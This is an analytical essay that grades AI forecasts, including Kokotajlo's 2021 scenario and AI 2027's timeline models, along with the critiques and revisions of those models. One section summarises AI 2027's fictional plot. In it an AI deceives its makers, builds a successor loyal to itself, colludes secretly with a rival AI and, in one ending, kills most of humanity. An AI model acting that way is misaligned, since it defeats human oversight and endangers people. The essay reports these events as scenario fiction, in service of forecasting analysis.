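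A little over half the claims were right, and one in five was wrong. The share that was right fell from 78% for 2022 to 50% for 2023 and 44% for 2024, although with only nine to sixteen claims a year the exact percentages mean little. Kurzweil's lists were also less accurate for more distant years.

The grader also spent only about an hour on the scoring, relied mostly on intuition and searched the web only when particularly unsure. Eli Lifland, who later wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, commented on the first scores and the grader changed several, but Lifland did not check them all.

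Other people judged some claims differently. The grader counted "We don't see anything substantially bigger", about the models of 2024, among the most impressive predictions. Kokotajlo agreed that the same claim was a miss when Collier (2026) interviewed him for the magazine *Asterisk* in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. The grader thought the prediction that excitement would fade in 2024 was one of the worst, but a commenter replied that it had seemed "completely on the money".

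There is also no baseline for comparison. Kokotajlo challenged future critics to produce their own story from 2021 with as much detail and better accuracy, but hardly anyone had written one. He thinks dozens of people could have done as well but were busy building AI or trying to make it safe. That may be true, but it leaves us with one forecaster, whom people remember partly because he did well. *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* (2025), in which a less famous forecaster assesses his or her own similar year-by-year timeline, begins with "probably D" for a prediction that an AI-written post would become popular on the forum LessWrong. Kokotajlo had predicted a more popular AI-written post for 2025, and neither he nor Collier could remember it happening.

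### Close on products, less close on factories

The *Asterisk* interview took the comparison into early 2026. Here are some of the main claims:

| Claim | Year in the story | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue repays training costs in about a year | 2023 | Close: OpenAI's sales reached a rate of over $2 billion a year by the end of 2023, when training runs cost $100 million or more |
| The US and China fight over chips | 2024 | Right, but American export controls came in 2022 |
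| New factories ease the chip shortage | 2024 | Wrong: most new factories were late and the shortage got worse |
| AI plays Diplomacy at expert level | 2025 | Meta's Cicero did well in 2022, against people who did not know it was an AI |
| Models run longer before they answer | 2025 | Right |
| AI assistants become useful | 2026 | Right, though not through game-playing |
| Hundreds of millions talk to chatbots | 2026 | Too low: more than a billion people use AI |
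| The internet splits into ideological territories | 2026 | Did not happen |

Kokotajlo told Collier that he had simply asked what the obvious next step was. A model that predicts text can be made to write it, which gives you a chatbot. A chatbot can write notes to itself before it answers, and several models can check each other's work. He extrapolated model sizes from published trends in computing power, much as the better forecasters of the 1960s had done with computers. He said that getting the exact years right was partly luck.

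Kokotajlo correctly predicted when AI assistants would arrive, but not how companies would build them. He expected companies to train language models on games, but they used mathematics, coding and web research instead, because processing video games is expensive and would have brought in little extra revenue. His prediction about the date still came true because there was more than one way to build an assistant.

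*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* counted seven new chip plants between 2022 and 2024. Three seemed able to make chips relevant to AI, and none could make the most advanced ones. Collier raised the common suspicion that people who forecast early dates for AI underestimate how long things take in the physical world. Kokotajlo called this a myth, pointing out that he had underestimated chatbot use, predicted no acceleration in growth and been sceptical about self-driving cars.

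That defence is only partly convincing. Chatbots spread over phones and computers that people already owned, so their spread is little evidence about factories. It is also odd to claim credit for scepticism about driverless cars, since Waymo was already selling driverless rides in Phoenix when the essay appeared. But one wrong forecast about factories can't establish a general bias either.

### Why the propaganda did not arrive as described

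The grader did not count the technical and social claims separately, but had the impression that the technical ones had held up better. The largest failure supports that impression. Kokotajlo said he had "basically missed" on AI propaganda, which had happened on a much smaller scale than he feared, and the separate ideological internets never appeared.

His usual explanation is that governments, companies and campaigns were slower to use the technology than he had expected, although he told Collier that he was no longer sure. Slowness can't be the whole explanation. Someone at OpenAI had told him that its product teams in effect train ChatGPT to keep users and sell them better subscriptions. If that is right, companies are willing to optimise for people's reactions when it makes money, and changing their users' politics presumably makes them much less.

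Politics also changed direction. In 2021 many technology companies leaned left and moderated posts accordingly. Kokotajlo assumed that AI would make this moderation more effective, and that conservatives would then leave and build their own services. Instead, companies moved away from heavy moderation, Elon Musk bought Twitter, and some companies that had leaned left began to support Donald Trump. These changes explain fairly well why the split didn't happen, because conservatives had less reason to leave. They don't explain why Russian or Chinese propaganda wasn't more visible, since those governments made no similar change.

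Collier suggested that people are hard to persuade on core political beliefs and that AI models are hard to slant. xAI has had only limited success in giving its chatbot Grok different politics from its rivals. Kokotajlo answered that openly partisan chatbots had never been his main worry, because a competent propagandist would use a bias too slight to notice. But to train a model to do that, a company would have to measure whether each user's opinions had changed, which both thought would be difficult. A change of political opinion can take months and have many causes besides the chatbot, so it is harder to measure than a click. In the 2021 story, campaigns get around this with random polling, and Kokotajlo seems to have underestimated how hard this would be.

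One of the story's mistakes was its claim that most Americans already got their news from sites such as Twitter and Reddit. The researcher Katja Grace soon pointed out that this was probably an exaggeration, because many older Americans used television, radio and print, and many others went straight to news sites. Propaganda on social media would therefore reach fewer people than the story assumed, however good the AI was.

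Kokotajlo also admits that the propaganda might be as large as he predicted but invisible, or might be negligible, so the prediction can't be scored. One reader of the interview argued that he was right if flattering chatbots and recommendation systems count as influence on public debate. That stretches the prediction's terms, somewhat similar to how Kurzweil counted the cores on a chip as separate computers.

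The change in American politics seems to best explain why the predicted split did not happen, and the difficulty of measuring persuasion seems to best explain why the predicted propaganda did not appear. Kokotajlo was roughly right about when good language models would arrive, but neither explanation has much to do with that timing, so he could have known every model's release date and still been wrong about the internet of 2026.

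### The objection from conjunction

A story like this one can be mostly right even when it is unlikely to be right in full, and mostly right may be all the reader needs. A standard objection is that such stories multiply assumptions. In the earlier example, ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, had only an 11% chance of all coming true. But if each step would still have an 80% chance after earlier steps had failed, then on average eight of the ten would come true, and the chance of getting at least seven would be 88%.

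The average drops sharply when the steps depend on each other. If the first failure ruins everything after it, the expected number of true steps is

0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8^10 ≈ 3.6

Most stories fall somewhere between the two. The AI assistants Kokotajlo predicted arrived without the game-playing he expected to produce them. His prediction of a divided internet could fail much more easily, because it required companies willing to censor with AI, a backlash, and rivals able to build complete alternatives.

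People are bad at noticing this fragility. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) gives the best-known demonstration. It describes Linda, who is single, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. When 142 students were asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement, 85% chose the second. That answer is wrong because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, and the error is called the conjunction fallacy. On a version with rating scales, 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the same mistake.

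In another experiment, closer to AI scenarios, they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and the average answer was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations, and their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high. The invasion gave them a reason for the break, so the break seemed more likely. Similarly, students thought an earthquake in California that caused a deadly flood was more likely than a deadly flood anywhere in North America.

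Some of this may not be a fallacy. Different people saw the two versions, and an analyst who had not thought of Poland may have learned something from reading about it. If so, the group with the shorter question had underestimated the risk. But an analyst who knew every way a break could happen would still have to give the shorter question the higher probability. *Conjunction Fallacy*, a LessWrong essay, uses the Istanbul result to ask how many details readers' favourite futurists add to their predictions.

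Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* reviews a long dispute over whether such errors disappear when people think in frequencies instead of probabilities. This suggests an easy precaution for readers of a scenario. They can imagine a hundred possible futures and ask in how many the outcome happens, then in how many of those it happens the way the scenario describes.

Writing several scenarios creates a different problem. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2017, first published in 2001), Tetlock and Lebow asked experts how likely the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had been to end in violence. Some of the experts first divided the violent endings into smaller groups, according to whether the fighting stayed in the Caribbean, how many people died, and whether nuclear weapons were used. They then rated a violent ending as more likely overall, although dividing the possibilities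 had not added any. Psychologists call this unpacking. Each ending becomes easier to picture and is given a little more probability, which raises the total.

LeCompte's *Expert Political Judgment* summarises Philip Tetlock's finding that flexible, self-critical "foxes" forecast politics better than doctrinaire "hedgehogs". But in Tetlock's scenario exercises, the foxes got the most carried away by the scenarios and gave competing futures probabilities that added up to well over 100%. One remedy is to make people check the total. Collins's *Better forecasting* describes a later forecasting tournament that included this check in its training on scenario writing.

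### What the detail is good for

Kokotajlo acknowledged to Sun that any such scenario is extremely unlikely to happen exactly as written, and that each is one branch in a tree of possible futures. He would like other people to write more scenarios, so that readers stop treating one as certain. That should reduce overconfidence in a single story, but Tetlock's results suggest it could also make dramatic outcomes in general seem too likely, unless someone keeps track of the total probability assigned to them.

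His main defence is that writing a story teaches you things that listing probabilities does not. Describing a future month by month can expose a gap you can't fix in a scenario that looked sensible, or show that every step makes sense in one that seemed absurd. A story also gives people something definite to disagree about, whereas they can argue over "fast" and "slow" progress for hours before noticing that they mean different things.

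Writing a future history year by year can also raise questions that nobody had asked. When Kokotajlo got to 2026, he had to decide what chatbots would say when millions of people asked them about their feelings. He guessed that companies would at first train chatbots to give dull, approved answers, but that users would get bored and competition would produce chatbots that talked about their pains, pleasures and hopes. He called the result "chatbot class consciousness", a joke about Marx. By 2026 the approved denials had given way to more varied answers, but Kokotajlo admitted that he had probably put too much weight on market forces. Collier pointed out that the makers of Claude and Grok seemed to have chosen those personalities out of conviction.

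An unpublished scenario he wrote while working at OpenAI also led him to realise that once one company is clearly ahead, those a few months behind have a reason to start calling for safety regulation. Such an insight is useful without a date and even if the rest of the scenario never happens.

Tversky and Kahneman would probably have agreed with much of this. They wrote that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and help set bounds on its probability, but that they can be highly misleading as the main way of estimating it. One reason is that a story tends to follow a plan through a series of likely steps to success. The plan can also fail in many ways, each too unlikely to include in the story, but together these failures may be as probable as success.

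## AI 2027: how its dates were derived and what society it describes

Kokotajlo's 2021 story stopped in 2026. *AI 2027*, which he published with four co-authors on 3 April 2025, continues in the same manner to 2030. In the story, AI takes over programming at one American company in March 2027 and, in one of the two endings, far exceeds human ability at everything by December. This time the team published its forecasts and code alongside the story, so outsiders could check how it derived the dates.

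Most of the numerical work in AI 2027 went into dating AI milestones. Its forecasts of jobs, protests and politics are largely judgement, and they depend on AI dates that one author revised to later ones within five weeks of publication.

### How the team wrote it

Kokotajlo's co-authors included Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative; Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy; and Romeo Dean, a computer science student at Harvard. Scott Alexander rewrote their material in a livelier style. As in 2021, they wrote one period at a time, asking what would happen next. They repeatedly reached an ending, threw the draft away and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, a kind of wargame, and on comments from more than 100 people, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues.

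The story's five supplements cover computing power, when a superhuman AI programmer might arrive, the speed of takeoff (the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human ability), the goals AI systems might develop, and security at AI companies.

The team wrote AI 2027's "race" ending first, as the outcome it found most plausible. It then wrote the "slowdown" ending by starting from the same crisis and asking what would most likely leave humans in control, so this ending is closer to a conditional forecast. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that neither ending is a recommendation.

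### From stumbling agents to superintelligence

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals. In mid-2025, AI agents can order a burrito or add up a month's expenses, but they often make mistakes. By the end of the year, OpenBrain is building the world's largest data centres and has trained Agent-1, which is especially good at helping with AI research. OpenBrain then uses each model to help build the next.

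The team expresses this help as an uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the company's progress on algorithms. An uplift of 1.5 means OpenBrain makes as much of this progress in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI. Overall AI progress speeds up by less, because better algorithms account for about half of it and the rest comes from more computing power.

| Date in the story | Event | Uplift |
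|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | OpenBrain's researchers work with Agent-1 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 nearly matches the best human research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 is a superhuman coder | 4 |
| June 2027 | Most of OpenBrain's staff can no longer contribute usefully | 10 |
| August 2027 | AI surpasses the best humans at all AI research tasks | 25 |
| September 2027 | 300,000 copies of Agent-4 work at about 50 times human speed | 50 |
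| December 2027 | Superintelligence, in the race ending | not given |

An uplift of 50 is small for such an enormous workforce, because by then OpenBrain doesn't have enough computing power to run all the experiments its researchers can think of.

In October 2027 a whistleblower reveals that Agent-4 seems to be working against its makers. It has learned to value success at its tasks over the honesty OpenBrain tried to train into it. A committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using it while a Chinese rival is two months behind.

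In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4, American and Chinese AIs make a secret deal under cover of a peace treaty, and in mid-2030 the resulting AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 against carrying on. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and trains models whose reasoning people can read. Superintelligence still arrives in April 2028, only four months later than in the race ending, and a small group of executives and officials controls it.

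### METR's time horizon

The later dates depend heavily on a superhuman coder arriving in March 2027. To meet the definition in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

One of AI 2027's two models extends a trend measured by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR timed skilled people on a range of software tasks, then had AI agents try the same tasks. Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer, so METR could estimate the task length at which each agent would succeed half the time, called its 50% time horizon. Task length is measured by how long people take, so an agent with a five-hour horizon may need far less than five hours to do the same work.

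*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports results for 11 leading models released between 2019 and 2025. The 50% horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, doubled every 212 days, or about seven months. The 80% horizon doubled every 213 days but was much shorter. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) puts the gap at about two doublings, so AI should reach 80% success in 14 months on tasks it now completes half the time. Lifland and Jurkovic used the 80% figures.

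If H0 is the horizon today and d is the doubling time, the horizon after time t is

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

Suppose AI systems have a horizon of 5 hours, and we want to know when the horizon will reach 2,000 hours, about a year of human work. That is a 400-fold increase, which takes about 8.6 doublings because 2^8.6 is about 400. It would take about 60 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, and about 35 months if it doubles every four.

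The choice of doubling time therefore moves the date by two years, and in early 2025 either doubling time was consistent with the data. The trend since 2024 was much faster than the one since 2019, but it was based on only a few models. METR's own extrapolation gave an 80% chance that AI would become able to do tasks that take a person a month between mid-2028 and mid-2030, or as early as the start of 2027 if the faster trend continued.

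A horizon also depends on which tasks and people METR chose. The people it timed were not top experts and did not know the tasks beforehand, so horizons measured against an expert on familiar work would be shorter. An AI system with a 2,000-hour horizon on tidy, self-contained tasks could not necessarily replace an engineer for a year. Lifland and Jurkovic allowed for this in their estimates of the horizon a superhuman coder would need on METR's tasks. Lifland's central estimate was ten years of human work, while Jurkovic's was six weeks.

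### When each doubling is shorter than the last

Lifland and Jurkovic started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic a 40% chance, that growth would be "superexponential", with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. They argued that going from one-month to two-month tasks probably requires fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. The recent speed-up in METR's data also supported superexponential growth.

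The first doubling then takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.6, and so on. The time needed for n doublings is a geometric series:

t = d + 0.9d + 0.9²d + … = d × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1

As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 10d, which is 45 months. An infinite number of doublings fits into less than four years, so the horizon becomes infinite around December 2028. The same relation written for the horizon is

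H(t) = H0 / (1 − 0.1t/d)^6.58

where the bracket reaches zero at t = 10d. Here is how long the two kinds of growth take from 15 minutes, before any other adjustment:

| Horizon to reach | Doublings | Constant 4.5 months | Each 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks of work | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| Ten years of work | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| A trillion years of work | 53 | 238 months | 45 months |

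If the doubling time stays constant, Lifland's stricter requirement puts the arrival of a superhuman coder more than two years later than Jurkovic's does. If the doubling time shrinks, the delay is only eight months, and even the absurd third target adds just eight more. The forecast date therefore depends little on how good a superhuman coder has to be, provided one accepts that doubling times will shrink.

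With these central values, the curve alone would give a horizon of about 38 hours, roughly a working week, in March 2027, but the scenario requires a horizon of years. Reaching that by March 2027 requires faster starting values or AI speeding up AI research, an effect Lifland and Jurkovic included in every version of the model, even the one they labelled exponential. They also added about four months to make the coder fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one because companies have better models internally than they sell. They then ran the simulation thousands of times with inputs drawn from ranges. Lifland's median from this model was August 2027.

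### The dispute over the curve

Almost a million people visited the scenario's website in its first few weeks. Computational physicist titotal (2025) went through the code and, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, objected to the shape of the curve, its fit to past data and the way the team had presented it.

The objection to the curve's shape is that the date it reaches infinity depends only on the initial doubling time and the 10% reduction in each successive one. The curve could start at a nanosecond, with a trillion-year horizon required for a superhuman coder, and it would still reach that milestone before the end of 2029. A Reddit user ran a similar test on the full simulation, cutting the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date stayed in mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035. The full model was more sensitive to its starting point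 than the curve because only some of its runs used the curve, but the result still looks bad for a model that is supposed to extrapolate from present abilities.

Lifland replied that the chance of superexponential growth depends on the starting horizon. The arguments that each doubling will take less time than the last are stronger at long horizons, so anyone who starts the model from nanoseconds should also lower that chance. He changed the model so that superexponential growth became more likely as horizons lengthened, and he let the 10% reduction per doubling vary. His reply is a fair answer to the nanosecond test, but it does not show that doubling times will shrink by about 10% at the horizons that matter.

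To check the fit to past data, titotal extended the model's central curves back over METR's results. The superexponential curve did not match them at all, and the exponential curve matched only moderately well after the speed-ups were included. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* replies that titotal in several places demands too close a match with the past. This objection has some merit, because the team expected progress to speed up. But titotal also ran a test that does not depend on the team's parameters, fitting two different superexponential curves to METR's eleven data points. Both fitted almost equally well, yet one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. The data were too few to determine which curve was right, so choosing between them was a judgement.

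Running the simulation backwards exposed another problem. It gave AI research in 2022 an uplift of about 0.6, as if AI tools had made researchers slower. Jurkovic's own estimate was that the tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3 to 30%. In December 2025 the team reported a bug in this code. The programmers had meant to interpolate only the part of the uplift above 1, but the code interpolated the whole uplift. Halfway between an uplift of 1.1 and one of 8.5, it gave 3.06, where the intended formula gives 1.87. The intended formula can't fall below 1, so the bug also explains the 2022 result. The bug had made the median date for the superhuman coder about nine months too early.

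The dispute over the wrongly drawn graph was easier to settle. The scenario's website showed a smooth curve rising through METR's data towards a superhuman coder in 2027. Alexander and Kokotajlo posted versions of it when new AI models came out, and Alexander called it *AI 2027*'s prediction. But no version of the simulation had produced that curve. Its caption said that each doubling got 15% easier, while the simulation used 10%. The original graph also left out the two oldest AI models and gave the newest a horizon of 30 minutes when METR had measured 15. Lifland compared the curve with simulation runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, and agreed that it did not represent them. People had been comparing new AI models with the curve, but those comparisons could not confirm or refute the forecast.

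Lifland revised the model on 7 May 2025, before titotal's critique appeared, mainly in response to comments from Peter Johnson. The median from the time-horizon model moved from August 2027 to February 2029. The largest change, a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, added 13 months. A change to the superexponential growth curve, which attracted most of the criticism, added five.

The team's openness made these corrections possible. *The practical value of flawed models* describes how its author looked through the code and set the chance of superexponential growth to about zero because it seemed suspicious. Anyone who disagreed with an assumption could change it and see how far the date moved. In December 2025 the team added a disclaimer to *Timelines Forecast* saying that it relied substantially on intuitive judgement, a reliance that readers of its graphs could easily have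 missed.

### Why FutureSearch expected a later date

Lifland preferred the second model, which he and Jurkovic called "benchmarks and gaps". It starts from RE-Bench, a set of realistic AI research problems with automatic scoring. The forecasters estimate when AI will match what the best human could do on it in eight hours. They then estimate how many more months it would take, at the 2024 pace of progress, to get from that system to a superhuman coder.

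Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a curve to past RE-Bench scores, but titotal found that the simulation did not use it. The forecasters instead entered their own date ranges. Lifland said the curve had informed those ranges, although his ran from September 2025 to January 2031 and the curve pointed to 2026.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied independent estimates for the same model. Two of its forecasters estimated the gaps. These are the medians, in months at the 2024 pace:

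| What the AI still has to manage | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Much longer tasks | 18 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 11 |
| Work without ready-made feedback | 6 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 2 |
| Skills specific to leading AI companies | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| High speed at low cost | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 14.7 |

Lifland's medians add up to roughly 42 months and FutureSearch's to 75, though medians don't add exactly. FutureSearch was more optimistic about long tasks, the part that rests on METR's trend, so its later date comes from the parts that the trend leaves out.

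The largest difference is in feedback. On RE-Bench an agent can check its score at any time, and the agents in the original study did so about 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts. Much of the agents' success came from making small changes and seeing whether the score went up. A programmer at an AI company often has only a vague idea of what colleagues want, and the colleagues may disagree or change their minds. FutureSearch doubted that skill on RE-Bench would carry over quickly to this kind of work. It also thought that Lifland and Jurkovic had too little data to assume that AI would soon handle codebases many times larger, particularly if companies had to generate artificial training data at that level of complexity.

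FutureSearch's median from this model was 2032. Its overall median was a year later, because governments might intervene, China might invade Taiwan, or a leading company might stumble. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* adds that companies may not make superhuman coders their top priority. These medians came from only three forecasters, but their reasons are specific, and experiments can test the disagreement about feedback.

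### The year in the title

The story's date is earlier than the forecasters' overall medians. In April 2025, Lifland's overall median for a superhuman coder was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028. The year 2027 was roughly the mode.

The May revision moved the median in Lifland's preferred model from December 2028 to March 2030, but the most likely year only shifted from 2027 to a near tie between 2027 and 2028. The title was therefore still defensible, even though the revision made the milestone considerably less likely to arrive by 2027.

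Readers had some excuse for the confusion. The website's introduction says that the scenario "represents our best guess", and the explanation of the AI Futures Project's later medians stayed in a footnote until November 2025, when the project moved it to the introduction. By then many people knew the scenario only as a prediction of AGI in 2027.

During 2027, the scenario's AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing humans at everything. Kokotajlo and colleagues call this pace roughly their median guess, but think it could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower, so what takes a year in the story might take anywhere from ten weeks to five years. The scenario thus combines a modal starting date with a near-median speed, and the chance of getting both about right is smaller than the chance of getting either one right.

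Moving the story of AI 2027 three years later would mean changing its events as well as its dates. The team's takeoff forecast assumes a superhuman coder in March 2027, and the team says a later arrival would also imply a slower takeoff. The politics would also change. In the slowdown ending, the Vice President runs in the 2028 election while superintelligence is arriving, and the committee argues over whether the candidates may use it for their campaigns. If the superhuman coder arrived in 2030, someone else would probably be in office, and voters would have had three more years to get used to weaker AI.

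### From OpenBrain to everyone else

For most of 2027 in the scenario, AI changes OpenBrain far more than it changes the country. The company keeps its best models for its own research and releases only weaker ones. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes the result as a data centre full of superintelligences in an otherwise unchanged world. Software research doesn't have to wait for factories or permits, so AI capabilities can advance well ahead of deployment. This is a coherent answer to economists who expect AI to spread slowly, at least for the part of the scenario that doesn't depend on building factories.

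In AI 2027, AI affects jobs gradually at first. In late 2026 junior software engineers struggle to find work, while people who can manage teams of AIs earn a great deal. After OpenBrain releases a cheap version of Agent-3 in July 2027, companies almost stop hiring programmers. By October AI does 25% of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024, yet unemployment has risen by only about one percentage point over the year. The team says AI has also created jobs but does not calculate how many. None of the five supplements models employment, although this is probably the forecast that matters most to ordinary readers.

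AI 2027 also gives exact figures for public opinion. In late 2026, 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. By July 2027, 25% of Americans approve of OpenBrain and 60% disapprove, and in October 20% name AI as the country's most important problem. In a footnote about a Pentagon contract, the team says it chose a specific arrangement to be concrete and was not at all confident in it. The polling figures seem to have been chosen the same way, since the team had no model for calculating them.

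The government gets involved mainly out of fear of China. In the story China, which has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, begins to pool its AI research in mid-2026 and steals Agent-2 in February 2027. The President then puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team. By August the White House has plans to seize rival companies' data centres, and after the October leak it sets up the joint committee. In the slowdown ending the government carries out a version of the plan with the companies' consent, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%.

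AI 2027 projects each country's computing power and describes the theft in technical detail, down to thieves copying the model from 25 servers in under two hours. These details show how a theft could happen, but they are weak evidence for whether it would happen in February 2027 or how a president would respond. For those parts, the team relied on judgement, helped by the wargames. These judgements matter a great deal to the plot, because the strongest argument against pausing Agent-4 is that China is only two months behind. With a lead of a year, the committee could have investigated for months and still been ahead.

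Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that their method changes over the course of the scenario. For dates up to the end of 2026, they mostly extended trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. After that, the forecast depends mainly on AI's effect on AI research, and they found the results much harder to predict. For the steps from superhuman coder to superintelligence, they estimated how long humans alone would need and then shortened the time to allow for AI's help. By the time the scenario reaches October 2027, they are guessing at the strategy of systems more capable than the best humans, which they compare to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

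The physical economy changes last. *Introducing AI 2027* has most of the economy automated by about 2029, little more than a year after superintelligence. It bases this speed on the roughly one million cars that American factories build each month. Converting a tenth of the car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month, which would then help build more factories. The scenario compares this to the conversion of industry in the Second World War, but makes it about five times faster because superintelligences direct every step.

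The team then estimates how fast a robot economy could grow by using car factories as a guide, since a car factory produces roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year. If robots could build factories as readily as factories build cars, the robot economy might double about once a year, compared with about once every 20 years for the present world economy. This rough calculation assumes that materials, energy and permission to build keep up. In the scenario, governments give permission by creating special zones where most regulations don't apply. The scenario has no probability distribution for the time between superintelligence and an automated economy, so readers can't use the team's AI dates to calculate the chance of mass automation by 2030.

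Both endings also cover mass unemployment only briefly. In 2028 people lose their jobs, but AI systems in government manage the change so well that people are "happy to be replaced". Tax revenue grows as fast as the economy, politicians become generous, and by 2029 people are living on a basic income. The two endings describe this in almost the same words, although the AI is plotting against humanity in only one of them. Under a slower takeoff, AI might take many of those jobs years before it could run a welfare system this well, and we could then infer little from the date of superintelligence about how people without work were living in the meantime.

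## AI 2027 and Situational Awareness compared with events up to late 2026

Kokotajlo and his co-authors have been checking *AI 2027* against events since early 2026. In February they estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the story's speed, and in August they raised the estimate to about 75%. In November, an outside investigation of one AI company convinced them that AI was already speeding up AI research more than it did at that point in the story.

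Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay published in June 2024, made 2027 a popular date for AGI before *AI 2027* came out. In both works, the forecasts about technology have held up better than those about governments.

### A speed for a story

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) explains the forecasters' method. They write a detailed path into the future, wait a while, and check whether events are roughly following it. If so, they estimate how fast events are moving relative to the forecast, then stretch or compress the rest of the timeline to match. They call the ratio of actual to predicted speed a pace multiplier. A multiplier of 0.5 means that a quantity is changing half as fast as predicted.

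They graded 15 numerical predictions this way and got an overall pace of about 65%, but the categories differ a lot:

| Category | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Coding benchmark | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Revenue of the leading company | $18 billion a year | About $20 billion a year, at OpenAI |
| Valuation of the leading company | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
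| Uplift in AI software research | Rising through 2025 | Far behind |
| Computing power | Fast growth | Mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |

AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, would rise 13 points by mid-2025, but it rose only 2.5. Respondents to a separate survey also overestimated progress. They expected a best score of 88% by the end of the year, and the actual best was 81%.

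Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a central run of the AI 2027 team's April 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph on the scenario's website. That graph was drawn incorrectly, so anyone who checked new AI models against it would have thought progress was well behind the forecast when it was about on schedule.

The uplift score, 17%, is the strangest. One of the scenario's authors explained on Second Thoughts that it was so low mostly because the team had changed its mind about where uplift stood in April 2025. In an invented example, a forecaster thinks uplift is 1.3 and predicts 1.6 a year later. At the end of the year, she decides that it was really 1.1 at the start and is now 1.35. Uplift has risen by 0.25, which is 83% of the rise she predicted, but measured from her original estimate of 1.3 it has risen by only 0.05, or 17%. The low score reflects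 a real error, but mostly one about the starting point, so it is a poor measure of the speed of progress since.

Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough, so Lifland and colleagues added two other methods. One tracks revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. For this method, the forecasters must also guess how much a company would be earning when it reached the milestone. The other method, which they prefer, tracks coding uplift.

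An uplift of 1 means that AI gives programmers no help, so the quantity that grows is the uplift minus one. If U0 is today's uplift and d is the time in which the excess over 1 doubles, then after time t

U(t) = 1 + (U0 − 1) × 2^(t/d)

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months for the uplift's excess over 1, and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, giving a date of May 2028.

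The target matters less here than it did with time horizons, but the starting point, which is how much AI was helping programmers in 2026, matters a great deal. A METR study had found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff gave answers averaging 4. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers unchanged, starting from 1.04 gives a forecast of spring 2030, and starting from 4 gives September 2027, two and a half years earlier.

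The evidence for the doubling time is similarly weak. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the first figure was a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, and the second was a geometric mean from a later survey. Lifland and colleagues suspected that staff overestimate their own speed-up, but argued that the trend would still be fast if this bias were constant. That is true, but the bias is not constant when the respondents and the averaging method change between surveys.

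The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. When the AI Futures Project averaged by category, it got between 58% and 66%. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The second method gives a higher figure because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. The team prefers averaging by category because it is most uncertain about how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power, and because the team can track capability directly.

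That is a sensible reason, but weighting categories equally also has a drawback. If six equally weighted categories average 65%, for instance, and one of them is at 17%, the other five average about 75%, so one disputed guess about uplift could shift the result by about ten percentage points.

### From a speed to a date

The conversion from pace to date is a single division. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, and its takeoff runs through 2027. January 2027 was 21 months ahead and December 2027 was 32 months ahead. At 65% of the predicted speed, these become

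21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months, or December 2027

32 / 0.65 ≈ 49 months, or May 2029

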